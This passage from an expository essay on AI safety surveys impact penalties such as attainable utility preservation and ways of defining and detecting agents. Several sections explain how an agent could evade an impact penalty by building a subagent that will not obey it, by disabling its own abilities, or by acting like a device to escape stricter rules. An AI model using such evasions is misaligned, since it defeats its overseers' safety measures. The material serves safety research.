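A similar problem appears in research on impact measures, which are penalties meant to keep an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a main reward $r$ and a list of auxiliary goals $u_1, u_2, \dots$, which may be random. $Q_{u_i}(s,a)$ is how well the agent could expect to do at goal $u_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. Writing $\varnothing$ now for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

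$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{u_i}(s,a)-Q_{u_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

and the agent maximises

$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{u_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary goals. If an agent breaks a vase, it can no longer do well at goals that involve the vase. If it seizes a factory, it can do better at many goals. The formula penalises both the loss and the gain. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that hides to avoid being switched off is more able to achieve its goals than it would be after shutdown. In their small grid worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

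The penalty concerns what *this* agent could achieve, so the agent can avoid the penalty by building another agent, as Stuart Armstrong showed in a 2020 post, *Appendix*. In his example, an agent stands in a long corridor and gets its reward when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the agent can't reach without teleporting. The agent starts two moves from a teleporter and needs one more turn to jump to the red button.

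Suppose each turn of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. The table gives the agent's ability to reach the red button after each possible action, counting the turn it spends on the action.

| Action | Turns to the red button | Ability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | $0.9^4\approx0.656$ | 0 |
| Step towards a teleporter | 3 | $0.9^3=0.729$ | 0.073 |
| Move along the corridor, staying two moves from a teleporter | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |
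| Add a part to a subagent | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Do nothing while the subagent walks to a teleporter | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |

If $\lambda$ is large and the agent has nothing to build with, it zigzags down the corridor and never gets close to a teleporter, as the designer intended. But if parts for a subagent are within reach, the agent can build one without moving closer to a teleporter. After that, the agent does nothing forever. Because the formula compares the agent's action with doing nothing, the penalty is then zero whatever the subagent does. The subagent walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

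If the walk takes 30 turns, the reward is worth $0.9^{30}\approx0.04$ at the start. If building takes 10 turns and the subagent needs three more, the reward is worth $0.9^{13}\approx0.25$, about six times as much. A robot that can teleport is now free to act, although the first agent's measured ability has never risen. Armstrong notes that if the agent itself had to be on the blue button, the subagent could carry it there.

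The penalty plays the same role as $R$ did for the coin AI. Requiring the subagent to inherit the agent's objective wouldn't fix this either. Armstrong points out that even if the subagent has exactly the same objective, including the penalty, the penalty still refers to the first agent's abilities.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures "indexical" because they depend on what one particular agent can do. The review reports that subagents can defeat a penalty on gains in the agent's ability, but not a penalty on losses. For example, an agent that gives its only legs to a subagent becomes less able to reach the red button and is penalized, unless the subagent still obeys its orders.

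The penalty on gains gives an agent a reason to build subagents that won't obey it. In a longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong imagines a subagent walking past the red button. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the first agent could have the button pressed in one turn, so its own measured ability rises. It avoids the penalty only if the subagent won't obey. A penalty on losses tends to do the opposite. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility will favour subagents it can easily stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and the future is uncertain.

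### Can the penalty cover subagents?

The designer could make the penalty cover more turns by comparing "act, then do nothing for several turns" with "do nothing throughout", rather than comparing one action with one turn of inactivity. In the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a commenter explained that this would not detect the subagent in the corridor, because the auxiliary goal counts only the first agent's visits to the red button and the subagent never goes there anyway. The commenter suggested choosing auxiliary goals that a subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. If the agent builds a subagent, the world will change even while the agent does nothing, and the penalty will reflect that change.

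Armstrong replied that penalising the creation of subagents requires a general way of identifying them, which he suspected was impossible. The commenter answered that the designer only has to identify the starting state. That is true of this goal, but the goal penalises every departure from the starting state, including moving a coin into its slot. To penalise subagents more heavily than useful work, the designer would still have to tell them apart.

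Armstrong's other reply, which doesn't depend on a definition, is that the designer has to set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something, and building a subagent may carry a lower penalty than any safe way of doing the job. A commenter on *(In)action rollouts* doubted that a subagent could keep the agent's score constant on every auxiliary goal and over every period unless the subagent did nothing. Armstrong grants that a long list of goals would restrict the subagent in many ways, but the subagent only has to reduce the penalty, and a capable one can satisfy many restrictions at once. His examples show that the loophole exists, but how often an AI could use it against a long list of goals remains an open question.

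Adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty raises the problem of definition again, because the subagent needn't make choices. Armstrong says it could go straight ahead without thinking, or even be a boulder that the agent has set rolling. It makes little sense to ask how well a boulder could do if it pursued the red button, but a robot whose program can't make it turn is no more able to reach the button than a boulder rolling past it.

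An earlier note, *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis*, sorts possible controls by whether they limit the existence, creation, influence or independence of subagents. It warns that an imperfect definition gives an AI a reason to build whatever falls just outside it. For instance, if a designer required the AI's influence to end when the AI stops, the AI could build powerful subagents that undo their work if anyone destroys the AI, and otherwise carry on. The note also tries to define subagents by how much information they process. A robot that opens one of a hundred doors at random, for example, has a 1 percent chance of finding a paperclip, while one that hears and understands an announcement of the right door is certain to find it. The note predicts that this definition will probably fail without some further idea.

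Even a perfect definition of a subagent wouldn't close the loophole, because an agent can use it without building one. Suppose the route to the blue button passes the red one. As the agent nears the red button, its ability to reach that button grows, and the penalty rises. But if the agent first disables its ability to turn, it can walk straight past without ever being able to step onto the red button. Armstrong concludes that an agent can restrict its own future actions to evade any penalty based on what it *could* do. Building a subagent is one way to do this, and self-modification is another.

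### Conditions on outcomes

The designer can avoid all these detours by stating the restriction as a condition on outcomes and applying it to every action. For the coin AI, let $R'$ be the statement that no machine hits anyone as a result of what the AI does. The criterion for every action $b$ is then

$$\bar b\to(G\land R').$$

Pulling a lever, installing a routine, building a robot and building a chip-swapping device all have to pass this test, so the AI gains nothing by moving an action from one category to another. Building a robot without the stopping routine fails if the robot would hit someone, and passes if the robot works in a locked, empty room.

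Research on impact measures supports this reply, with one qualification. Armstrong's "twenty billion questions" measure leaves out what any agent could do and compares a huge list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with what they would have been otherwise. If "otherwise" means that the AI had never acted, a subagent makes no difference, because its effects count just as the AI's own do. But "otherwise" could instead mean that the AI had done nothing on its *last turn*. Then, if the AI builds a subagent and does nothing afterward, the actual state $s_t$ equals the comparison state $s'_t$ on every later turn, at least in a predictable world, so any measure of the distance between them is zero. Although the facts are all about the world, this comparison still gives the AI's own latest action a special role.

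An agent can also use an ordinary model of consequences to distinguish good subagents from bad ones. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) treats subagents as new physical processes that an agent can start. In its example, an agent running a car factory can add a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One version of the line stops on a signal, and an equally expensive version doesn't. An agent that considers what happens after people press a button to change its goal has an incentive to avoid the unstoppable line. The designs that accept the change ignore some of those consequences in advance. They send the stop signal only after the button press, so the second line makes ten more unwanted petrol cars, which loses 20 points. The loss comes from an outcome that the decision rule didn't count, not from the lack of a rule about agents.

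The condition also has to specify which outcomes matter. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who works on impact measures, said that a useful measure probably can't be independent of human values. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions put the Earth very slightly off balance, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone has a trivial impact by comparison. The original $R$ avoided this difficulty because it specified one routine in one program.

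A condition on outcomes may also give the AI a reason to manage what other people do. If the coin AI must ensure that nobody in the room gets hit by anything, it might lock everyone out. The words "as a result of what the AI does" exclude accidents that would have happened anyway, but they require a comparison with some other course of events. Naiff and Goel find problems with each obvious choice of comparison. An AI that compares the world with its initial state has a reason to stop other people from changing things. An AI that compares the world with one in which it never acted has a reason to undo the effects of its work, even after people have come to rely on them. If a self-driving car on a bend compares its next move with doing nothing from now on, it is comparing that move with a crash.

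A condition on outcomes can also take effect later than a limit on power. Under the inaction baseline, Armstrong's subagent is forbidden to press the red button but allowed to acquire the ability to teleport. Turner and colleagues' penalty was attractive because it was meant to discourage an agent from gaining power before the agent did any harm with that power. A designer who wants that protection has to count dangerous concentrations of power as forbidden outcomes, whoever holds the power.

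*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) requires that any subagents or successors an AI constructs also obey shutdown commands. The AI has separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The first four take strict priority over the task in every choice. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability of a safety violation, including for agents that create other agents. The bound depends on how accurately the AI has learned each score and how well it plans, so even a restriction that applies to every action can fail if the AI's estimates are wrong.

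Those estimates are the largest practical drawback. To check the original $R$, the coin AI only had to confirm that a new program contained the stopping routine. To check $R'$, it has to predict what the robot will do among people for as long as the robot runs. For an AI that acts only on proofs, this brings back the Löbian obstacle. An AI that reasons with probabilities can still use the simpler check as evidence, since a robot without a stopping routine is more likely to hit someone. But it would also make the same inference about a new version of itself or a runaway cart.

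## Can an agent be recognised from its behaviour?

To check a condition on outcomes, the coin AI has to predict what a robot will do among people. People often make such predictions by asking what the robot is trying to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a definition on this habit in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of predicting a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, we would apply the laws of physics to every circuit, which would take far too long. From the design stance, we would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks, but the best chess programs were already too complex for that. From the intentional stance, we ask which move would be best for a player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

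On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that ascribing beliefs and goals to it predicts what it does. There is no further question of whether it "really" has them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, recognised that this might make everything an agent. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He excludes the lectern because the ascription has to give us predictions we didn't already have, and we chose the lectern's beliefs to fit what we already knew it would do.

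According to Dennett, we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who is looking. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle and so don't need to talk about beliefs. A woman answers her telephone and learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. A human who overhears this predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including a narrowly avoided collision. Dennett argues that a Martian who saw only particles would miss a real pattern, because the car would have arrived by almost any route.

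### From a thermostat to an agent

We can say that a thermostat turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But the same mechanism, connected to a float and a valve, will regulate the water in a tank, so little about it concerns rooms or heat. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear that can hear complaints, and enough knowledge of geography to expect cold weather in Winnipeg in December. It also learns to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and more natural to say that its beliefs are about heat. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which it starts to represent the world.

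A designer who wants a sharply defined class of agents would have to choose a threshold along this path, and there may be several paths. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of capacities that include representing the environment, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room. Chai and Railton count both as agents with low agency profiles. To rank one above the other, a designer would need a way to weigh the capacities.

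### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that its outputs serve. Many systems fit both descriptions, so the comparison depends partly on which is simpler. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current position, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

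Let $x$ be the inputs a system has received and $y$ its outputs. An observer gives each device rule $d$ a weight $w_d$ and each goal $u$ a weight $w_u$, with the weights in each family adding up to 1. The two families then assign these probabilities to what the system did:

$$M_d=\sum_d w_d\,P(y\mid x,d),\qquad M_g=\sum_u w_u\,P(y\mid x,u).$$

If the observer starts with even odds between the families, Bayes' rule gives

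$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west in a room with a coin to the east and a charger to the west. The observer considers two goals, the coin and the charger, with weight ½ each. A robot with either goal takes the best step with probability 0.91 and each of the other three with probability 0.03. The observer also considers two devices with weight ½ each. One drives east with probability 0.91 and in each other direction with probability 0.03, and the other moves at random. The robot goes east three times, so

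$$M_g=\tfrac12(0.91^3+0.03^3)\approx0.377,\qquad M_d=\tfrac12(0.91^3+0.25^3)\approx0.385.$$

As the robot drives east toward the coin, the probability that it is an agent is 49 percent, almost unchanged from the start, because a coin-seeker and a machine that just drives east make the same moves. Then a box blocks the way, and the shortest route to the coin leads north around it. The probability rises to 96 percent if the robot goes north and falls to 3 percent if it pushes against the box.

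These figures depend on which devices the observer has thought of. Suppose the observer adds a third device that drives east but turns north when something blocks it, and gives each device a weight of ⅓. After the same four moves, the probability that the robot is an agent is 59 percent instead of 96.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different fixed rules. The table shows their results converted into odds.

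| Path of the triangle | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | Device, over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The method had to classify the random path as the work of either an agent or a device, because it has no third category.

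On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent when the agent family allowed for changes of goal, but about a trillion to 1 for a device, for the same moves, when each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

An observer might hope to avoid such choices by including every possible program and giving a description of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, as AIXI does. But one of those programs is an interpreter that reads a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. With an interpreter of $c$ bits, we can rewrite any agent as a device whose description is only $c$ bits longer. Therefore

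$$M_d\ge 2^{-c}M_g,$$

and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also count computing time. Everything may then look like an agent, because a goal comes with free planning while a device pays for its calculations, so they propose a handicap for goals. They call the result a subjective probability, and it is only as good as these choices.

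Later researchers have measured the same idea differently. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the original tests used only small grid worlds, and extends the approach to more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the two families with a score for how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal. A high score means that the system is unlikely to have succeeded at that goal by accident.

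### Every behaviour has some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which systems behave as if they were pursuing a goal. They pair a system with an imagined environment in which an event called success may occur. The system behaves like an ideal agent for that environment if no other behaviour would make success more likely to happen there at least once. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system believes.

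Every system passes this test, because if a goal is certain to be achieved whatever the system does, all behaviours are equally good, including the lectern's. McGregor and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, which requires the system's behaviour to be the *only* best one for some goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they prove that all deterministic systems, and no others, meet this condition. A deterministic system always responds in the same way to the same history.

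To prove one direction, we can imagine an environment where a deterministic system can no longer succeed once it departs from its actual behaviour. Its actual behaviour is then the only optimal one. The robot that pushes against the box is therefore a perfect agent, if we say it believes any other move would destroy the coin. For the other direction, a system that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic systems, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. If that average equals the best possible chance, each system in the mixture must do equally well, so the random behaviour isn't the only optimal one.

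McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge to the approach in *Agents and Devices*. It defeats any test based only on whether a goal exists. But the calculation with two families also weights the goals. A goal that has to list every move takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so an observer who favours short descriptions will give it very little weight. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't distinguish a natural ascription from a contrived one, and suspect that doing so requires considering the limits of real agents.

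Limits on an agent's memory can make its goal hard to recognise. A driver wants to take the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Always turning leads to the first exit, and never turning misses both. If the driver turns with probability $p$ at each exit, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is ½. The only best policy is therefore to turn at random, and an observer who doesn't know about the missing memory may see no goal in that behaviour.

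Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. If the robot drives away from the coin, it may not want the coin, or it may want it but be wrong about where it is. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers studying language models are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs. The paper suggests that systems that write and run software may be easier to interpret, because they have more chances to act in ways that contradict what they say. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would.

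### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency requires choices like these. They start from a definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and pursues that goal by adapting its actions to what it observes. To judge whether a system meets each condition, they argue, the observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

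Whether we recognise an agent from its behaviour depends partly on choices the observer makes. When a person walks with a stick, we can draw the agent's boundary around the person alone or include the stick. We need a causal model to judge whether something is the source of its own actions, even in cases that seem clear, such as a bird flapping its wings or a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. In some cases, one reasonable choice of variables for that model reveals an agent where another doesn't. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having that goal, and the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to dismiss the goal as meaningless. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule that produces the output counts.

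Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work. The choice of boundary is arguably different from the other choices, since we have to specify a thing before we can ask anything about it. They accept that it may be different, and base their argument on all four conditions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about goals, arguing that researchers can measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

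Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But frame-dependence doesn't so easily rule out objectivity. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet everyone who measures it relative to the platform gets the same answer. Abel and colleagues do, however, lack an equivalent for agency of the rules physics has for converting a speed from one frame to another.

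Kagan and colleagues prefer to look at how a system processes information. Their first class of systems reacts without memory. The second has memory but follows a fixed rule, and in the third the rule itself changes with the system's own activity. Agents must belong to the third class, but belonging to it isn't enough. The classification still depends on how the observer describes the system. They put on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second. Telling the second class from the third requires a line between memory and program, and the calculator could fall on either side of it.

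If the AI's decision rule includes the label "agent", the AI has to use the programmer's way of separating agents from everything else. An AI that uses the concept of an agent only for prediction can draw the boundaries differently when that works better, counting the person and the stick as one system for some purposes and two for others.

### Predicting what has never happened before

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a LessWrong post, recommended Dennett's definition to people who work on AI safety. It said they should ask how well the intentional stance will predict each future AI system's behaviour, instead of arguing about whether these systems will "be agents".

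Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this isn't enough to support the arguments that AI is dangerous. According to those arguments, an AI will do something new and disastrous once people deploy it, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "it has a goal" only means that ascribing the goal has predicted its behaviour so far, we still need a reason to expect the predictions to hold in a situation unlike any we have seen. Suppose the coin has always been beside a lamp. We would have predicted the same behaviour whether we assumed that the robot wants the coin or that it goes to the lamp, so we can't tell from its past behaviour what it will do when someone moves the lamp.

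jbkjr answered that we can require the ascription to work in new situations as well. To meet this requirement, our model of the robot would have to resemble whatever actually produces its behaviour, so we would need assumptions about its design and training. In jbkjr's view, these assumptions explain why the intentional stance works for a particular system, and the stance still defines what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed. The exchange leaves Dennett's definition standing, but the evidence about new situations has to come from somewhere other than the definition. Experiments that move the coin or the lamp can supply some of it, as can knowledge of how the robot works.

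Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that inner workings are part of what people mean by an agent. If someone steers a metal ball with a hidden magnet, the ball may seem to pursue a goal, but it isn't an agent on its own. Abel and colleagues could answer that we drew the boundary in the wrong place, since the ball, the magnet and the person together do pursue the goal. Either way, someone who watches only the ball will wrongly expect it to keep pursuing the goal after the person stops steering it.

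### Dormant agents and agents that act like devices

An AI can use a behavioural definition without ever deciding that something is an agent. Suppose the coin AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the robot seeks the coin and a 40 percent chance that it just drives east. Someone is about to move the coin to the west side. If a coin-seeker would reach it with probability 0.9 and an east-driving machine with probability 0.1, the robot's chance is

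$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58.$$

The AI can plan with this number, and if the robot turns west, it can revise the 60 percent.

This works less well for an agent that hasn't done anything yet. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a file on a disk contains a program that will try to take the coin. The program would start by itself on one of the next thousand days, each equally likely. After 500 quiet days, the probability that the file contains such a program is

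$$\frac{0.001\times0.5}{0.001\times0.5+0.999}\approx0.0005.$$

More than a year of watching has only halved the probability. If the program is instead waiting for an event that hasn't occurred, such as the coin reaching the slot, watching doesn't lower it at all. And if the AI never considered programs that wait, it will treat the file as a device that does nothing, much as we treat the lectern.

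McGregor and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows how a system *would* respond to any sequence of inputs. A dormant program's known behaviour then includes its response to the event that wakes it. A real observer, however, has seen only what the system did in the situations that came up. Kagan and colleagues similarly distinguish the capacity to act from its display. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intended actions.

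An agent can also be active and still look like a device. A guard robot that wants to protect the coin may spend every night following the walls, and the test in *Agents and Devices* would classify it much as it classified the triangle that turned at walls. In the grid world, an experimenter could deliberately steer the triangle in circles, and the calculation would still favour a device. The guard isn't trying to hide, but if the AI's decision rule treated agents more strictly than devices, an agent that knew about the rule would have a reason to behave like a machine on a fixed course.

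While the guard follows the walls, calling it a device rather than an agent does no harm, because both descriptions predict the same path. The mistake matters when someone reaches for the coin and the guard leaves its route. The AI could prepare for this by reading the guard's program, if it can get access, since the program contains the instructions for stopping a thief even when there is no thief.

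## Can an agent be recognised from its causal structure or its boundary?

An observer who can run experiments can test whether the guard robot is an agent without waiting for a thief. They can move the coin to another room, give the guard time to find out, and see whether it adopts a new routine. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition on experiments of this kind. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

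A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the calculation in *Agents and Devices* could misclassify such a rock as an agent, since it uses only a system's actual behaviour.

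### The mouse and the cheese

The formal version of the definition uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and slides to the other side otherwise. Its position ($X$) affects whether it gets the cheese ($U$), which is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The graph is $D\to X\to U$, and if the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

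$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.70.$$

Going left gives it a chance of only 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

A clockwork toy that always runs to the right would have the same graph as the mouse. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism $\tilde X$ sets the slipperiness $p$, $\tilde U$ sets the cheese's probable location $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter lowers $q$ to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, the mouse switches to going left, so there is an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 instead has the same effect, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. The toy would run right in both cases, so its graph has neither arrow.

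The discovery procedure finds these arrows without information about where the agent is. For each ordered pair of the six variables, the experimenter holds the other four fixed, changes the first, and checks whether the second responds. There are 30 pairs, and each may need checks at many settings of the other four.

A second stage separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter first makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by rolling a die to decide whether the mouse gets any. The mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way to reach the cheese. The mouse's reaction to $\tilde U$ passes this test because the cheese has no further effects in this graph to cut off. The experimenter then makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse can no longer affect anything, and it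 stops reacting to the cheese's location as well, so it had been reacting because of what its choice could achieve.

An arrow that passes both tests is *terminal*. The procedure labels $D$ a decision because a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and $U$ a utility because one leaves its mechanism. It assigns all decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

In these experiments, the mouse has to play many rounds under each new condition before the experimenter can infer its decision rule, and an exact answer would take infinitely many rounds. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Kenton and colleagues point to software simulations, where experiments are easy to run, and to thought experiments. Their proof that the procedure works assumes that agents always choose optimally and that only decisions have mechanisms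 with incoming terminal arrows. The second assumption excludes anything that adapts as an agent does but isn't one.

### Frozen policies and missing variables

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

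A rule in the coin AI's code that used this definition would therefore treat a robot with a frozen policy as an ordinary object, however well it searched for the coin, but would treat a clumsier robot that was still learning as an agent.

The appendix to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows that the answer can also depend on how someone models the situation. A mouse sees cheese on the left or right and walks towards it. If the cheese's location is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, the mouse's decision rule is always "go where the cheese is", so the procedure finds no agent. If the modeller instead makes the location a mechanism variable, the rule changes from "go left" to "go right" when the cheese moves, and the procedure finds an agent. The mouse behaves the same way in both models, and the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism.

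The alternative score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* doesn't need mechanism variables. A mouse that walks towards the cheese 80 percent of the time gets 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 under either description. But this score also depends on which variables we choose. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if we measure its goal-directedness towards its own actions, and a system may get a low score if we leave out the variable it is trying to influence.

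Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence in their own procedure. In their example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the utility if we leave out correctness instead. They call these labels frame-dependent, as Abel and colleagues later did for agency in general. The procedure finds agents and the arrows between variables, but only after someone has chosen the variables and decided which are mechanisms.

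### One agent or two?

The computer in another building that the coin AI took over is a good test case. Suppose the computer controls a shutter over the slot, and its owner's program used to open and close the shutter on a fixed timetable. An experimenter reverses the wiring, so that the command "open" closes the shutter. If this happens before the takeover, the timetable stays the same, so the procedure treats the shutter command as an ordinary variable. If it happens after the takeover, the AI learns to send the opposite command, so the procedure labels both the lever commands and the shutter command as decisions. It assigns them to one agent because they serve the same utility.

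This procedure is better than the four definitions that failed earlier. It can find an agent spread over two machines. Someone who runs it before and after the takeover can also discover that the agent has grown, without defining "attached" or "controlled". But the shutter command has to be among the variables from the start.

However, the procedure can't distinguish one agent from two that want the same thing. Kenton and colleagues show this with a human and a robot assistant that share a utility. Only the human knows their own preferences, and the robot has to learn them by watching. The procedure assigns every decision to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. It would also count a stranger who worked the shutter to help the coin get in as part of the coin AI.

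A system can also contain several agents at one level of detail and a single agent at another. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high prediction and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. Neither aims directly at the reward, but the whole system behaves as if the reward were its goal.

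Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain when the simpler description is legitimate. They translate the outcomes of a detailed model into those of a simple one with a map $\tau$, and changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one with a map $\omega$. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change $i$ that has a translation,

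$$\tau(\text{outcomes of the detailed model after } i)=\text{outcomes of the simple model after } \omega(i).$$

They prove that a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the actor-critic system. The system can therefore be correctly described as two agents or as one, depending on the level of detail.

This standard can sometimes distinguish a single agent on two machines from two agents with the same goal. Suppose getting the coin into the slot adds 10 points, while pulling the levers and opening the shutter each subtract 1 point. The table shows the total, and both machines have the goal of maximising it.

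| | Open the shutter | Keep it shut |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the levers | 8 | −1 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 |

A single agent that controls both machines chooses to pull and open. Two separate agents, each responding only to what the other does, might settle on the same choice, but they can also settle on waiting and keeping the shutter shut, because either would lose a point by changing alone. The detailed model then has two stable outcomes and the single-agent model has only one, so the abstraction fails. If the two agents could make agreements, they would probably choose to pull and open, and the single-agent model might then fit. Jørgensen and colleagues find that whether a group counts as one agent can depend on which notion of rationality we apply to its members.

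Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a group behaves like a single agent. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as an agent with its own preferences. Compared with a baseline that ignored the changes, this reduced the error by 89 percent when the median vote decided, and by 95 percent when voters were charged for the costs their votes imposed on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it increased the error by 9 percent.

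Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two situations, because any system can be said to pursue some trivial goal. They prove that, under certain conditions on the abstraction, parts that never respond to changes elsewhere can't together form a non-trivial agent. This result could help a designer rule out a hidden agent in a system of fixed components, although Jørgensen and colleagues call it only a first example of such a theorem.

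### Boundaries made of information

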